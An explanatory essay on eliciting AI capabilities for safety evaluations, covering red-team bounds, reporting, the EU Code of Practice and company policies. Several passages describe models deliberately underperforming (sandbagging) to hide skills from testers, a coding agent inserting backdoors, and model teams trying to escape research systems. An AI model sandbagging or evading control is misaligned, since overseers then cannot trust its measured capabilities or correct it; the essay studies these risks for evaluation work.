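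Bugs in the baseline inflate the gap by lowering the default score. Suppose a faulty test harness cuts off the end of some task descriptions, and the model scores 20%. Fixing the fault raises the score to 35%, and further elicitation raises it to 45%. The gap is 25 points if the fault is part of the product people use, but 10 if it is only in the evaluator's software. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning that ChatGPT and Codex keep, so most of OpenAI's improvement came from restoring something ordinary users already had.

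An average score doesn't reveal such faults. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it, even if a slight rewording would have avoided the refusal. Evaluators need to read the transcripts from both configurations, because debugging only the elicited one leaves the baseline's faults in place.

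### What to report about the budget

The International Network asks evaluators to publish much of what a reader would need, including reasoning effort, the method for combining attempts, the provider, the state of the safeguards and the uncertainty. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the case for adding the harness. For an elicitation gap, the report should give these details for both the default and the elicited score:

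| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of testing |
| Configuration | System prompt, harness, tools, internet access and safeguards |
| Running budget | Reasoning effort, attempts, and limits on tokens, time and money per task |
| Actual use | Average tokens and cost per task, and how many runs hit a limit |
| Choice of answer | How the evaluator picked between attempts, and whether an ordinary user could do the same |
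| Development budget | Hours of work, the testers' expertise, fine-tuning data, and the number of configurations tried |
| Test | Number of tuning and held-out tasks, both raw scores, the gap and its interval |
| Checks | How the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals and software faults |

The development budget is the easiest item for a report to omit, because nobody logs working hours as automatically as tokens. But two teams that allow the same number of tokens per task can measure very different gaps if one spent an afternoon on its prompt and the other spent three months on a harness.

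Evaluators who report costs in money also need to give the price per token, since providers change their prices and the same run may cost half as much a few months later. If the evaluator can afford it, reporting scores at several budgets is more useful than reporting one, because readers can find the budget closest to their own.

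## What evaluators may conclude about the most capable user

Safety evaluators usually want to make a claim about what people outside the test will get a model to do. Suppose a team spends a month trying to get a model to break into a simulated company network, and fails. The test gives only a lower limit on the model's capability, since the model can do at least what the team got it to do. To conclude that no customer will succeed either, the developer needs further assumptions that set an upper limit on what anyone will get the model to do.

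### From "we couldn't" to "nobody will"

Call the testers' best result T, and the best result that any of the feared users will reach U. The developer may conclude that U is no higher than T if four premises hold:

1. The testers are at least as skilled as those users and put in at least as much work.
2. They have at least the same access and budget, including the same version of the model, the same tools, and as much time and money.
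3. Nobody later finds a better technique that reaches those users.
4. Anyone who can't get the model to do the test task also can't get it to do the real thing.

In a case Redwood Research describes, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is larger than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. It seems safe there to assume that evaluators are at least as skilled as the users. But the same team could not match everybody who experiments with an openly published model. Evaluators also need two separate skills, knowing the subject and knowing how to configure a model. Biologists who have never built a harness may miss results that an engineer could get from the model, and an engineer may not recognise a good answer without knowing biology.

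Many less skilled users can be more likely than a few skilled testers to find a configuration that works. Suppose each of 20 testers has a 5% chance of finding one, and each of 10,000 users has a 0.1% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one tester succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The probability that at least one user succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or over 99.99%. Even if that user is a hobbyist with no malicious intent, publishing the configuration makes it available to everyone.

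The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who makes 60 attempts has a 55% chance of seeing only failures, while a user who makes 500 will almost certainly succeed at least once. Sixty failures in 60 attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5% per attempt in that configuration.

Access is harder to compare because different customers get different versions. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released this model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. According to OpenAI, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A test of OpenAI's public default would not establish an upper limit on what these customers,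 or someone who took over one of their accounts, could do.

Later techniques can overturn a result even if the testers did everything right. Step-by-step prompting raised arithmetic scores in 2022 without any change to the weights, so an upper limit an evaluator set for the same models a year earlier would have been too low. Redwood Research accepts that a developer's team probably can't match the whole machine learning research community. It therefore applies the argument only to a "stationary" deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed.

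A test task may be harder or easier than what an attacker would actually have to do. Many tests require an agent to finish a long job alone, whereas an attacker could step in whenever it got stuck, so these tests may make the model look less dangerous than it is. Written tests of laboratory work may make it look more dangerous than it is, because a good written answer is only part of what an attacker would need.

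OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. The two positions are compatible because a strong red team's result can be an upper bound for a named group of people using today's techniques, but it is only a lower bound for everyone else and for later years.

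### Dangerous performance that nobody asks for

Redwood Research uses the term human-bounding elicitation for tests that put an upper limit on how far a human adversary could push a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that a model will perform dangerously because something it encounters in deployment unlocks the behaviour, without any user trying to bring it out.

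A coding agent might insert backdoors (hidden ways into a system) into a company's software even if the employee who gave it the work typed a plain request and changed no settings. The difference between default and configured use therefore matters for human-bounding elicitation, but does little to help an evaluator assess this danger.

Both kinds of test use a stand-in. In human-bounding elicitation, a red team replaces the untrusted person. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the developer replaces the untrusted model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might. It is hard to find out how badly the real model might behave, because it may perform less well in the test than in deployment. It might avoid harmful tasks, imitate a mediocre human answer, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

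Training a model to help with every request should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance will show up on many training tasks. Sandbagging can be more selective. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects the underperformance. The developer may then wrongly conclude from the low score that the model can't collude.

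Training on human demonstrations can also miss what a model does best. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to work like those people might do worse than one that kept its own approach. The password experiments and *The Elicitation Game* show that fine-tuning can recover skills that researchers deliberately hid, but a model that hides a skill on its own may do so differently.

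Redwood Research judged in its essay that models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to, which weakens that assurance. The finding also weakens human-bounding tests, because a skilled red team can't establish the most that users could achieve with a model if the model holds back from the team but not from users.

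OpenAI now uses models as the adversary for some of these dangers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to escape from its research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, partly because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

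### The European rule

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the European rule on elicitation in Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter. Companies that sign must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. Those techniques must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario, and the expected context of use. That context includes products the company plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models unless the company can rule out similar use of its own model.

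Each signatory writes its own risk scenarios, so it influences which adversary its testers have to match. A company that imagined only unskilled adversaries would set itself a low standard. The general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits this problem because it applies whichever adversary the scenario describes. Overall, the rule is closer to testing for the strongest user than for a typical one.

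Under Appendix 3.4, testers should, where appropriate, get the version with the fewest safeguards, the system prompt and the model's written reasoning. They also need enough computing power for long and parallel runs, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Five testers working for 20 days provide 100 days of labour, about a tenth of what five attackers would provide working full time for a year.

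The Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code could still shape expectations in other countries as a minimum standard of practice. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by requesting access to a model or recalling it.

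### What the companies commit to

OpenAI has the most specific published policy of the three largest Western developers. OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could get from a model. Its testers use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions. If OpenAI intends to release a model's weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because attackers could fine-tune it too.

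This version of the framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for European and Californian regulators, repeats the principle that one round of elicitation gives a lower bound.

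Anthropic's early policy set numerical requirements, including spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, it replaced these with general requirements to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would improve the model's results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods can go out of date when new research appears. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on 8 July mentions elicitation only in the changelog. Anthropic still promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but it is harder to hold a company to that promise than to a percentage.

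Like the others, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies levels of capability that could bring severe risks. It calls these Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

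Companies' reports of what they do are a better guide than their policies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, produced a table called *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, which compares published reports on one model from each of eight companies with Appendix 3.2. The institute found relevant methods in three of the reports.

| | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
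|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and running time | Five attempts on long virology tasks, extended reasoning, flexible token limits | Twelve attempts on cyber challenges | 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tests, 50 on tests of deception |
| Harness and tools | Context resets and automatic summaries, code editor, terminal | Tools in cyber tests, scaffolding where relevant | Reasoning and reflection loops, tools in cyber tests |
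| Prompts | Revised after studying failures | Adapted where relevant | Open-ended conversations over several turns |
| Versions trained to be only helpful | Biological and related tests | Where relevant | None listed |

In its tests of machine learning research, Google DeepMind also split about 32 hours in two ways, using either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Because the total time is about the same, the comparison can show whether a model gains more from fresh starts or from longer runs.

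The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have tested their models carefully without publishing their methods, but outsiders then can't conclude anything from a low score. Even the fuller reports don't prove the premise about skill. Fifty attempts may be more than a lone amateur would make, but far fewer than a funded group would. OpenAI also didn't specify in its report which tests used which techniques. All eight models now have successors, so the table is evidence of reporting habits in 2025, not current practice.

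### The strongest user or ordinary people

An evaluator with limited time can either look for the most a model can do or measure what ordinary people achieve with it. The case for testing the strongest user is that small trials can miss rare users, and that users can share what they learn. Suppose one user in 1,000 could turn a model into a serious threat. A trial with 75 people, about as many as in the eight-week laboratory study, has a 93% chance of including none of them, while a product with a million users has around 1,000. Most of those 1,000 will be harmless, but a trial that included no one like them can't show what they could do.

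The average user's results are a poor guide to future results because experts can share their tools. An expert may need months to build a harness that anyone else can install in minutes, so the results of a trial of people who don't have it may already be going out of date.

Testing for the most capable user can exaggerate the danger. A developer's red team may have an unrestricted model, a large token budget and colleagues who trained the system. Few attackers have anything comparable, and a group that does may not need the model much. If such a group would succeed 85% of the time without the model and 90% of the time with it, the 90% score is a poor measure of the harm that releasing the model would add. Restrictions based on that score would still apply to everyone, and filters would block some legitimate requests from defenders.

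Uplift studies avoid this exaggeration by including a control group. They also capture what a red team's score leaves out, such as the symptoms that people failed to mention in the medical trial and the manual work in the biology laboratory. However, they are less suited to measuring what the rare, most capable user can do, and they are slow. New models came out during the biology trial. A developer would have to either delay every release by months to wait for a trial of that length or rely on results for an older model.

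For harms that are both severe and irreversible, evaluators should test with the most capable users first. If a well-equipped team can't get a model close to completing the dangerous task, a trial with novices is unlikely to add much. If the team succeeds, a novice trial becomes worthwhile because it shows how far the danger extends to less skilled users. OpenAI uses roughly this order. It runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and may follow them with "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI also recognises that a model can pass some of its tests without having reached a dangerous threshold, so a high score on those tests is a reason to investigate further.

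The order makes less sense for harms that come from many small cases. If a model helps thousands of people write slightly better scams, the total harm depends on what ordinary users do, not on the single best scam. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

### Naming the user

Evaluators can resolve part of the dispute by specifying the kind of user they mean. The claim that no user will manage a task is almost impossible to support, but a test can address the claim that nobody with an undergraduate degree and a chat subscription will manage it. Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in terms of particular kinds of people.

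| Threshold | Who the user is | What the model would make possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help towards a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | No date given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
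| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Developing a highly dangerous new threat | No date given |

(OpenAI also rates a model Critical if, with suitable equipment, it could complete the whole process without human intervention.)

The fixed dates in the last column matter because small gains add up. Suppose five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by four percentage points, together taking it from 5% to 25%. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before, every gain looks small, even though the novice is five times as likely to succeed with the fifth model as at the start.

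These profiles describe users' education and money but not how well they can configure a model. A biology graduate who types one-line questions fits the same profile as one who has spent a year building agents, though the second may get far more from the same weights. The European rule fills this gap by including misuse actors' elicitation abilities. A complete profile would cover education, money and elicitation ability, as well as the person's access, how many attempts they can make and whether they can use other people's harnesses.

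### One model, two verdicts

In this invented case, a developer tests whether a model can break into replicas of a small company's network. The developer has decided in advance that a 10% chance of a successful break-in is too high. The tests run without filters, so they measure the model's skill rather than its safeguards.

The first profile is a novice who makes plain requests, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and gives up after three attempts. The second is a team with five engineers and $2 million. It builds a harness that raises the chance to 6% per attempt, and it can keep trying until it gets in or is noticed. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, but each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the company, which then shuts the attacker out.

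For the team, the chance of getting in before the company notices is

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10) ≈ 39%

The same assumptions give the novice's chances over three attempts.

| User | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with plain requests | 1% | Up to 3 | 3% |
| Funded team with its own harness | 6% | No fixed limit | 39% |
| Novice with the team's harness | 6% | Up to 3 | 15% |

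The model passes the evaluation if the user is assumed to be a novice, but not if the user is a funded team. An uplift study of 30 novices would probably have found at most one break-in and no clear difference from a control group. The developer could reasonably keep the weights private, put filters on the public version and vet anyone who wants the unrestricted one.

The last row shows that the novice would also exceed the limit if the team's harness became public, even with no change in the weights, the novice or the number of attempts. The evaluator could justifiably say that a novice making plain requests was unlikely to break in, but not that novices in general were unlikely to.

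### Margins, outside testers and retesting

A safety margin allows for what the testers missed. Under the European code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises it, companies must leave a margin between a model's results and an unacceptable level of risk, and the margin must cover under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. Nobody has a reliable way to decide how wide it should be. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its fixed buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough for confident predictions. In the invented case, the novice's 3% was well below the 10% limit, but the harness multiplied the chance by more than five, which put it over the limit.

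OpenAI sometimes avoids the problem by treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. Astra shows why this can be sensible. OpenAI first thought the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded on 1 September 2026 that the model did. A company that had waited for proof would have applied the stricter safeguards later. But these safeguards also burden users of models that turn out to be harmless, so a company can't treat every doubt this way without restricting a great deal of useful work.

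Outside testers help if they try things that the developer's staff would not. If a company's own team has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous configuration and an independent team has a 50% chance, adding the second team lowers the probability of missing it from 30% to 15%. The reduction is much smaller if both teams use the same harness and ideas.

Signatories to the European code must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The code also forbids companies to store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. The companies' own policies leave more room for discretion. OpenAI promises outside capability tests when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and such tests are "available and feasible", while Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or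 appropriate". Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report whenever the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of all or part of a report. Reviewers can find bad reasoning in a report, but the report can't show them results from configurations that the testers never tried.

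Anthropic has also set a goal that would test the premise about skill in practice. It wants its internal red team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report such weaknesses. If outsiders keep finding serious weaknesses that the red team missed, the team is not yet an adequate stand-in for the strongest users. The comparison covers only people who choose to report what they find.

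Testing can also continue after release, when many more people are experimenting with the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's requirements at that stage include giving a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions, including versions with minimal safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and should normally let them publish within 30 business days. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in technique, even if the model's weights had not changed. Its current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it doesn't set an interval.

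Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model if a new harness makes it more dangerous. Redwood Research argues for periodic retesting only for software that stays secure on those servers. Once the weights have been published or stolen, the developer can warn people about a bad result but can't control the copies. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to estimate before release what people will learn to do with it over the following years, and needs a wider safety margin than a developer who can still change the product.
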